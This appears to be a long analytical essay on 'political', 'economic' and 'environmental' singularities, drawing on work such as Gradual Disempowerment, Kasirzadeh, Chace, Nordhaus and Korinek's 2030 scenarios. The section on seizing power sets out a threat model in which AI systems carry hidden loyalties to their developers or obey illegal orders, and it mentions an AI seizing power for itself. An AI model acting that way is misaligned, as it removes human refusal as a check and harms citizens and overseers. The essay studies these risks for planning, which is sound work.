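By January 2026 Hulme's definition no longer included its hopeful half, and AI Magazine gave it as the point "when we no longer know what is true". A society reaches that point when it has both convincing forgeries and no checkers that all sides trust. First, fakes become so cheap to make and so convincing that nobody can judge a recording by looking at it. People then rely on someone they trust to check it, such as a newspaper, a court or a friend who was present. Forgers start to imitate those sources too, and politicians start to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Eventually each camp trusts only its own checkers, and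 no evidence can settle a dispute between camps, including one about who won an election.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes much of this in a scenario set in 2040. In it, synthetic content first undermines official ways of verifying information, then trust in messages from people one knows.

The evidence is much better for the start of this process than for the end. A University of Exeter commentary on elections points out that one person with public tools can now produce disinformation that used to take substantial coordination. The United Nations Development Programme's *A post-truth future* likewise warns that generative AI makes fakes harder to spot. Neither shows that courts or newsrooms have lost the ability to establish what happened. The deepfake of WPP's chief executive wouldn't count as a political singularity, because people could still find out that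 it was fake. An election full of forged videos wouldn't be one either if the losers accepted the count.

### Handing decisions to AI

In Satalia's scenario for 2045, citizens submit their preferences through apps and wearables, and an AI continuously adjusts policy without elections. A real handover would probably be less obvious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes politicians who ask AI what legislation to pass, how to write it and what existing law means. As the law grows more complex, officials need more AI systems to check the first ones. Parliament still votes, but its members can no longer work out on their own what reasons there are to reject a bill.

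Governments have reasons to use AI administrators, which would be cheap and consistent and wouldn't take bribes or build power bases of their own. A state that refused to use them might also fall behind its rivals.

There is little evidence that any government has handed much of its decision-making to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but despite the title, Rama kept responsibility for the system. A more useful test than a system's title is whether officials can reject what it recommends and carry on governing. A cabinet that follows AI advice nine times out of ten hasn't handed over its decisions if it can still recognize when the advice is flawed.

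### Seizing power with AI

People who want to overthrow a constitution have always needed many others to help them. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this dependence restrains governments in two ways. A ruler who antagonises the army and police, or badly harms the population they come from, risks losing their protection. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

AI could remove both restraints. Suppose that armies, police forces and ministries automate their work for ordinary reasons such as cost, and a small group then gains control of the instructions those systems follow. The group might be a president and a few aides, or executives at the company that trained the systems, who could have built in a hidden loyalty to themselves. When the group gives an illegal order, nobody in the chain of command refuses, and automated surveillance identifies opponents before they can organise. This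 could happen even if the AI has no ambitions of its own and simply obeys. The danger also depends on how far one developer can get ahead of the others.

No group has yet taken power this way. The closest recent evidence is a dispute over who may set limits on military AI. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist similar pressure. People who build AI can evidently still refuse, but their refusal may not achieve much, since OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

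A coup in which AI writes the broadcasts but soldiers storm the palace would not count as a political singularity, because the soldiers could still refuse. An AI seizing power for itself would also be a separate problem, because arresting the plotters wouldn't solve it.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without a coup or a sudden jump in AI ability. Their argument has six premises:

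1. Economies, states and cultures now give people broadly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their dependence on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both influences weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
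5. Drift in one system makes it worse in the others, as when companies turn money into political influence and use the influence to make more money.
6. If several systems drift together, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Its best historical support comes from states that live on oil revenue. Such governments need less from their taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they can ignore everybody else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and unlike an oil state it might not need human soldiers or officials either. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

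Growing wealth would not rule out a political singularity. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where people keep a good income while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In the worse case, "absolute disempowerment", people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either would count as a political singularity if people couldn't reverse it. Voters have no direct say over the interest rates set by an independent central bank, but this doesn't count because their representatives can change the law and take the power back.

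Economic statistics don't yet show people losing their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of American national output for over a century and that consumers account for around 70% of spending. There is better evidence from 2026 of the pressures they think will drive the change. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

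Kasirzadeh's account also begins with small harms but ends in collapse. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights wear down a society's ability to recover. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust any source of information, so they can't coordinate a response, and regional wars follow.

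She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic showed how quickly a shock can spread, but most of the systems it disrupted recovered, so it is weak evidence for irreversible collapse.

The two accounts lead to different preparations. Backup power and independent communications would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they would do almost nothing in a country where the electricity works and citizens have no say in its use.

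### Jedlička's reply

The Czech philosopher Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts leave out the people who would object. He says the feedback loops in both accounts are all positive, meaning that each change encourages more of the same. In negative feedback, a change provokes a reaction against it, as when job losses lead to strikes, which lead to limits on automation.

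This criticism is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies. Still, neither paper describes resistance that works. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) similarly found little discussion of politics and social agency in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched for papers in September 2024, four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, so their review supports Jedlička's complaint about the field more than his complaint about that paper.

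Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could change the path:

- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.
- Mobilisation: people whose living depends on AI may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who lose work or autonomy organise against them.
- Lock-in: early choices become hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks.
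- Divergence: AI spreads differently under the European Union's labour protections, Chinese party control and looser American rules.
- Attachment and reactance: some people bond with AI companions and may come to defend them, while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and try to win it back.

Attachment to AI companions and lock-in could both speed up disempowerment. People who love their AI companions are unlikely to campaign for limits on them, and lock-in can preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. Jedlička therefore concludes that the future will branch, with no assurance that resistance will win.

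His anticipatory social singularity is one such branch. It happens when people act as though superhuman AI were already arriving or inevitable, and their response becomes strong enough to redirect how AI is built, used or governed. Protest or regulatory delay alone doesn't qualify. The response might fail, or it might prevent the technological singularity altogether, which would make the prediction self-defeating.

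Disempowerment theorists have a good answer, which is that resistance gets weaker the longer people wait. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers won't fire on the crowd. AI would remove both kinds of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people who see the problem coming may fail to stop it. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens may lose ground to countries that don't. Jedlička's own examples partly support the theorists. He cites the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

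Jedlička could reply that people can react before the police are automated. Many of the workers now at risk are also highly skilled, which may help them organise. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will react while they still have leverage, and Jedlička doesn't say when they will. He accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and he doesn't specify which conditions would make each mechanism decisive, so almost any course of events would fit his theory. His claim that expectations alone can redirect AI is easier to test.

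### The pacing debate of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that work. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly thought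 a slowdown might be needed, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September with an essay calling for a slowdown. Lotz (2026) reported on its sequel at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

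He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

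Expectation clearly caused this, as Jedlička's theory requires. The effect looks much too small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compares this with the waiting periods, using the group's model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
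|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers keep the waiting periods in place as AI advances. The training delay has less effect because other research continues during it, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. He and his colleagues want a far longer slowdown, which might incline them to play down a short one, but the same model estimates that the waiting periods have a considerable effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a delay can remove much of one company's lead while barely changing when the technology arrives.

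By early December 2026, the anticipatory social singularity had not happened. The reaction had changed one company's schedule and led to proposals for a law. If a government stopped a training run against the developer's wishes, that would be much stronger evidence for Jedlička's argument.

The year's events also complicate his picture of opposing blocs. He expected employees of AI companies to be among the loyalists who defend the technology's expansion, but they instead asked the government to help slow it down. That supports his general point that people don't watch passively. The employees' reason for asking, that competition stops any company from slowing down alone, supports the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

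### Plans that get in each other's way

Each kind of political singularity calls for its own preparations.

| Kind | What planners need |
|---|---|
| Loss of shared truth | Signed and dated public records; several independent bodies that can authenticate them; paper ballots |
| Decisions handed to AI | Officials who can explain and reverse a decision; laws that people can read without AI; practice in governing when the system is off |
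| Seizure of power | Limits on who can command AI systems; inspections for hidden loyalties; soldiers and officials who can refuse illegal orders |
| Gradual loss of influence | Measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes; taxes on AI revenue to fund human participation; international agreements |

Human officials who can refuse an order help protect against both a coup and a slow handover of decisions to AI. But they are slower than machines, so a country that keeps them needs its rivals to do the same.

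Other measures involve trade-offs. The easiest way to authenticate records is to put one agency in charge of them, but anyone who captured that agency could decide what counts as true. The University of Exeter commentary describes the same problem for elections, where protecting the vote can become "digital authoritarianism". Several independent authenticators would be safer, although they might disagree when agreement is most needed.

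Precautions against a coup can also help someone carry one out. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about how a small group could use AI to seize power, imagined leaders responding to the danger by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. Fear of a rival's coup could even make them speed up the AI race. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training runs carries some of this risk, so he wants a defined administrative process to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

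Remedies for gradual disempowerment can shift the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most paid work, a government could support people by taxing AI profits, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Giving voters more direct power would make it easier for anyone who can manipulate public opinion to steer the government, which would be dangerous in a country where people had already lost a shared way to test what is true.

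The hardest conflict is over who should be able to refuse a government the use of AI. When Anthropic denied the Pentagon certain uses of its models, it acted as a check that could stop a government from misusing AI, but it was also a private company deciding what an elected government's armed forces could do. A developer that can still control its models after an army has come to depend on them could block an unlawful order, but it could also disable the army for its own reasons. Planners would want developers to keep that control if they were worried about a coup by the government, and to lose it if they were worried about a coup by a developer.

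## Economic singularity

People would lose much of their leverage over employers and governments if nobody needed their work, and "economic singularity" is the usual name for the point at which this happens. But writers also use the term for two other events, which gives it three meanings:

- Most people can no longer earn a living by work.
- Economic growth becomes explosive.
- AI makes goods and services nearly free.

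In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) used "economic singularity" to mean the end of paid work, which he expected within three decades and well before superintelligence. *The Economic Singularity*, a discussion paper published on his website in mid-2026, uses a stricter definition, under which machines can do every task that people might do for money "cheaper, better, and faster". People would still cook, look after relatives and play sport, but nobody would pay them for it.

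The economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) whether improvements in computing would push the economy past a point after which growth would keep accelerating. Satalia uses the term "economic singularity" differently, to mean that goods become nearly free.

### Why the three can come apart

Computing has become nearly free without causing mass unemployment or unusually fast growth. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Food and clothing could become nearly free in the same way, and people would then work to pay for things that machines can't make more of, such as a house near the sea.

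Growth could become extremely fast while most people still had jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the American economy grows by 15% a year and 88% of the workforce is employed. Builders and electricians do very well in this scenario, so a new house would still cost money.

Paid work could also end without much growth. Suppose machines do every job for slightly less than people charge. Employers switch but save so little that output barely rises. Goods still cost money because land and energy do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of change "so-so automation".

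David Wood distinguishes losing economic value from losing the power to decide. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he argues that AGI could leave most people with no economic value and at the mercy of its owners, and that superintelligence could then take decisions away from everybody, including the owners. Either loss can happen without the other. Pensioners stop working but can still vote, and a skilled engineer under a dictatorship has economic value but no say in how the country is run.

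Wood thinks even owners who aren't bad people would put their own security ahead of sharing, because they would fear attack by one another. Chace's discussion paper tells a more hopeful story, in which an AI magnate fights regulation in the 2030s and finds that only people on his payroll support him. That outcome depends on the government still being able to enforce its orders, which it might not be if the magnate's systems ran the police.

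### The argument that paid work will end

Chace's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI, with robots where necessary, can do all the work that anyone would pay for.
2. It can do this work for less than a person needs to live on.
3. Neither customers nor the law reserve much work for humans.
4. So most people can't earn a living by work.

Economists usually attack the claim about AI's abilities by pointing to history. They argue that automation has destroyed jobs for centuries but has also created new ones, and that it is a fallacy to think there is a fixed "lump of labour" to share out. Chace replies that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, whereas AI replaces thought and will do the new jobs too. The historical record is also mixed. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks for workers in the United States roughly kept pace with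 automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks over the next thirty years.

Robin Hanson made a different complaint in *On Economic Singularity*, a response to Chace's 2016 book. He wrote that people declared "this time is different" in every previous automation boom, always mainly because of impressive demonstrations. This was a fair criticism in 2016, but there is now evidence from ordinary use. About half of conversations on Anthropic's Claude website look like delegation of a whole task, which shows AI doing many tasks, though still far from all of them.

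The remaining tasks can delay everything else. If AI designs a bridge in a minute and builders need two years to put it up, the bridge still takes two years. Builders become more valuable as design gets cheaper, and designers who can retrain can move into building work. This is a good reason to expect paid work to survive the automation of offices, but a much weaker reason to expect it to survive capable robots.

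Comparative advantage is an objection to the claim about cost. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Similarly, if AI is better than people at every task but in limited supply, it makes sense to use it where its advantage is largest and leave the rest to people.

This guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. Suppose a machine does in one hour what takes a person ten, and costs $1 an hour to rent. No employer will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for that work. If machines are so scarce that the rent is $200 an hour, the limit rises to $20 an hour. The premise therefore depends on how fast companies can build more machines. It also depends on the cost of living, because near-free goods could delay the end of paid work by letting people get by on very low wages.

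Chace's favourite example is the horse. America had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses today. Horses could still pull carts after 1915, and comparative advantage applied to them too, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Most horses today are kept because people enjoy riding them or watching them race.

People might also keep paying for human company, preferring a human nurse, priest or footballer even if a machine is technically better. Wood doubts this, predicting in *Disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024) that machines will show enough compassion and common sense to be the preferred choice for most tasks. But even a small preference for humans could support many people in a rich economy. American workers receive about 60% of national income. If the economy grew sixfold and people spent a tenth of that larger income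 on human service, workers would earn as much in total as they do today. Most of the customers would be owners of capital, though, so everybody else would depend on serving them for a living.

I find no knockdown objection

 to the argument for a world with cheap, capable robots, but for the next few years the tasks that AI can't do are a serious obstacle to it.

Chace also expects the change to be sudden. In the discussion paper's story, several companies release human-level AI agents in 2033. Firms that use them cut costs so much that their competitors must adopt them too or go bust, and most jobs disappear within months. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, gave a reason to doubt such a sudden change in a September 2026 debate at Harvard. He said that large firms have to reorganise their data and give AI the right background information before they gain much from it (Zhao, 2026,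 *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"*). This explains slow adoption now, but agents as capable as those in Chace's story could do much of the reorganising themselves.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus's route to explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution rather than on faster innovation. This elasticity measures how readily people switch to something as it gets cheaper. If it is above 1, they switch so much that they spend a larger share of their money on the cheaper good, and if it is below 1, they spend a smaller share.

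Suppose better computers make capital per worker effectively ten times as large in an economy where capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, capital's share rises to 51%, and growth accelerates because the fastest-improving input becomes ever more important. If the elasticity is 0.5, capital's share falls to 6%. Computing then becomes so cheap that further improvements hardly matter, and growth depends on labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus makes the related point that consumers can't eat what their iPhones produce, however much they value it.

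Nordhaus examined American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012 to see whether people spent a larger share on whatever had become cheaper. They tended to spend a smaller share, which points away from explosive growth. He also tested six predictions about production. These included that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches and that capital's share of income should head towards 100%. Hanson reports in *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted four of the six, with productivity growth slowing. According to a summary titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

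These results describe an economy without large language models. By late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI. Even so, Nordhaus would probably find today's national statistics unremarkable. Zhao reports 4.1% unemployment in September 2026 and no marked jump in productivity. This is weak evidence against a break, because Korinek and colleagues calculate that very different futures would produce nearly the same statistics until 2027.

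Economists have also begun to model automation by how many tasks AI takes over from workers, rather than by how easily information can replace other inputs, as Nordhaus did. In the newer models, capital's share of income can rise even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, because workers lose whole tasks and the pay that went with them. Spending patterns from the last century can't show how many tasks AI will take over.

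### Three scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek and colleagues built such a model to compare three possible futures for the United States, without assigning probabilities to them. Anthropic, which sells AI, published it through its own institute. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that Korinek and McCrory are economists at the company. The team also used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic has an interest in making AI look valuable, but little interest in forecasting mass unemployment.

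The model divides all work into tasks and treats each instance of a task separately, so AI can review some contracts while lawyers review others. AI either helps a worker or replaces one. A scenario consists mainly of five assumptions: how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks appear.

The productivity gain is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the share of tasks done with AI and the gain on each of those tasks. In the "substantial" scenario this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a worker or machine getting 57% more done. GDP rises by more than 3% because higher returns also attract investment.

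Labour's share of income depends on how many tasks workers lose. In the "extreme" scenario, no new tasks appear for workers, and AI does 30% of existing tasks, replacing the worker in nine out of ten of them. Workers therefore lose 27% of their tasks. Reducing labour's 60% share by the same proportion leaves about 44%, close to the full model's 45%.

Displaced workers then have to find other work. In the model, 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and only these occupations are exposed to AI. Moving between cognitive and other occupations is slow, because a software engineer, for example, needs time to become an electrician. Pay in cognitive jobs also takes time to fall. Both delays cause unemployment.

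The starting values come from 2025 and 2026. Records of Claude use suggest that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, and the team assumed, based on surveys of firms, that people use it for a tenth of the work within those tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
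| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

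In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their combined pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. A hospital or building firm planning for this future should expect to compete hard for staff, despite high unemployment.

None of the scenarios is an economic singularity in Chace's sense, since most people still have jobs. The model can't produce Nordhaus's kind either, because AI speeds up research a little but the resulting ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Any self-improvement has to come from the modeler's assumptions, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require self-improvement.

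The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%, but opinions varied widely. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions the calculation needed, so the median leaves out most of those who were unsure. The result also reflects people's beliefs about AI and is not evidence about the economy.

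### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Average pay depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. Compared with no AI, average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher under the main assumption, 9.2% lower if capital is much harder to add, and 30.1% higher if investors will supply any amount at the usual return. Scarce capital hurts workers because they lose tasks to machines without getting plenty of cheap machines to work with.

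Unemployment depends on how fast pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed if their pay is very slow to fall. If it adjusts immediately, only 2.6% are unemployed, but cognitive workers' pay is 42% lower than it would be without AI. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could therefore miss a large fall in pay.

The team also modeled so-so automation, keeping AI's abilities at the substantial level but assuming that AI usually replaces workers, creates no new tasks and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. Slow growth with a lot of displacement could therefore be politically harder to manage than an economic boom.

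Outside economists who read a draft raised problems that the team hasn't resolved. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, because cheaper work can attract more customers. Others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show, or that the model underestimates AI's effect on technological progress. The model also leaves out capable robots and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and put others out of work, both of which would make the extreme scenario worse for workers.

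A sceptic can accept the model and still expect little to happen, because the modest scenario's effect on GDP is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's own estimate. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, called a singularity "still science fiction". He argued that AI systems pose little threat of runaway improvement because they choose the best action within "small worlds", where designers have specified the possibilities in advance. His argument fits a chess program better than the general-purpose models that people now use for law, software and research.

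His warning about how to weigh unlikely events has held up better. He describes an unarmed mugger who promises a victim a million dollars next week in return for his wallet. If the victim simply multiplies the prize by its probability, handing over the wallet can look sensible even when the chance of payment is tiny. A finance ministry could make the same mistake by spending heavily on a scenario only because its projected figures are so large. It needs either some evidence that the scenario is likely or preparations cheap enough to justify without that evidence.

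### Insurance, taxes and ownership

The modest scenario requires little beyond existing unemployment insurance and retraining. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises moderately, but unemployed people may need help for longer. The median survey respondent expected a displaced worker to search for work for about eight months, while most American states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks. Legislators can extend benefits within months if the insurance fund has already built up reserves.

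The extreme scenario would roughly triple unemployment. It would also require wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job, because ordinary unemployment benefits don't help a worker whose pay has fallen by 42%. If paid work ended altogether, neither kind of insurance would make sense because there would be no next job, and people would need a permanent income from another source.

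Governments can start paying people quickly. Chace's discussion paper gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments supported much of the population at short notice. However, they largely borrowed the money and couldn't have continued for long.

A lasting programme needs a tax base that doesn't depend on wages. Without AI, a flat 25% tax on all wages would raise 15% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the tax would raise about the same amount of money, but this would be only 11% of the larger GDP. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its previous level would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

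Taxing capital, the obvious answer, could lower wages if it discourages investment, because scarce capital lowers wages in the model. McCrory suggests taxing consumption instead, but the United States has no national consumption tax, and creating one would probably take years of legislation and administrative work. He also suggests a "token tax" on the output of AI models, which he compares to taxes on carbon and tobacco. A tax designed to discourage an activity is an awkward way to fund pensions, because it raises less money as the activity declines.

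Changing who owns AI takes longer than any other preparation for an economic singularity. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar argue in *The End of History?* (2024) that once AI can decide what to produce and how, the remaining economic problem is who gets the output, which depends on who controls the AI. Chace worried in 2015 that a basic income alone would leave most people living on handouts while a small minority owned nearly everything. A public fund that held shares for citizens would give them a claim on the profits.

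To pay out 9% of GDP a year at the extreme scenario's return of 8.3%, such a fund would need assets worth slightly more than a year's GDP, or about a quarter of the country's capital. If the economy grew at 2% a year and returns were 6.5%, a government that saved 1% of GDP a year would need about 40 years to build the fund. A government that expected the extreme scenario by 2030 would have to borrow to buy shares, or require companies to hand some over.

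Most countries couldn't do the latter, because the companies that own the most valuable AI are based elsewhere. In the discussion paper's story, two countries nationalise the AI companies based there, and countries that host none need transfers from those that do. A country without AI companies could still tax its residents' consumption and buy foreign shares, but it would have to buy the shares before expected profits pushed up their price.

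## Environmental singularity

An economy in which machines did all the work would still need land, energy and somewhere for its heat to go. Hulme's environmental singularity covers both losing and gaining control of the planet's ecosystems, and each outcome needs its own definition:

- Loss of control: ecosystems or the climate change in ways that people can't stop, even if they remove the original cause.
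- Gain of control: people, or AI systems acting for them, can choose the state of the climate and the main ecosystems and keep them there.

People influence the planet's ecosystems but have never controlled them. They can ruin a fishery and sometimes restore one, but they can't make it rain on demand. "Losing control" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase for what people could lose, which is a climate and ecosystems stable enough to plan around.

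### Whether either would be a break

Loss of control could be sudden even if the damage that causes it builds up gradually. For example, fertiliser can wash into a clear lake for years with little visible effect, until algae block the light and the plants on the bottom die. Cutting the fertiliser back to last year's level then won't clear the water. Ecologists call this change a regime shift, and the threshold at which it happens a tipping point.

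It is much less clear that the whole planet could tip in this way. Hughes (2013) points out that life on Earth has gone through abrupt and massive changes before, but considers it uncertain whether people will soon trigger another, partly because scientists don't know whether local tipping points can add up to a global one. Lenton is more alarmed, and argues in *Tipping positive change* that people are already triggering damaging tipping points. To avoid worse ones, he proposes finding and triggering "positive" tipping points towards sustainability. Solar panels may be an example, since more sales lower the price, which leads to more sales.

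Gaining control would probably start by continuing present trends, with better forecasts and more successful restoration. It would break from those trends if someone could set the world's temperature, because a failed harvest might then result from a decision. The two outcomes could also happen together, since reflecting sunlight back into space could cool the planet while carbon dioxide went on acidifying the oceans.

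### People, technology and resources

In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera published a model that allows for both runaway growth and decline. As Sandberg reports it, the model links population P, technology T and the stock of non-renewable resources R. With the terms slightly rearranged, the yearly growth in population is:

P' = k₀ [1 − e^(−aTⁿ)] [1 − P/K] P, where K = f T^q R/(R + C)

The first bracket rises towards 1 as technology improves, so k₀ is the fastest rate at which the population can grow. K is the number of people the planet can support, which rises with technology and falls with scarcity. When R has fallen to the level C, the planet supports half as many people as it would with the same technology and plentiful resources. When R is a ninth of C, it supports a tenth as many.

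Technology, T, follows a second equation, T' = h [P/(U + P)]^m T. When the population, P, is far below U, more people make technology grow faster. When it is far above U, extra people make almost no difference and technology grows at the steady rate h. Resources shrink as people use them. Taagepera tried one version in which resource use per person levels off as technology advances, and another in which advanced societies recycle so well that use per person peaks and then falls towards zero.

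At the start, people are few, technology is simple and resources are plentiful. More people invent more, and better technology supports more people, so growth keeps speeding up. The outcome depends on which of these starting conditions ends first:

| What changes first | Result |
|---|---|
| Resources run low | Population levels off and later probably falls |
| Recycling improves, or use per person levels off | Accelerating growth continues until one of the other changes happens |
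| Population becomes large while resources remain | The growth rate itself grows exponentially, until it nears k₀ |

Population never reaches infinity in this model, because growth can't exceed k₀. But Taagepera noted that the model can shift from one mode to another, possibly over very short periods, so it allows for breaks.

The model leaves out people's choice to have fewer children, which began to slow real population growth around 1970. The equations might describe robots better, because robots don't make that choice and factories could multiply them far faster than people can reproduce. The model also treats nature only as a stock of materials, so it doesn't account for a society that recycles perfectly but still destroys its forests.

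### What AI uses now

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In April 2026 the agency expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030. By November it had raised this forecast to roughly 1,000 TWh, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The new forecast implies growth of about 16% a year and assumes that governments carry out the policies they have announced.

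Data centres' electricity demand is growing very fast by the standards of electricity, but it is still a small part of the total. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives IEA figures for world demand of 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to 3%, and they would account for about a tenth of the increase in world demand.

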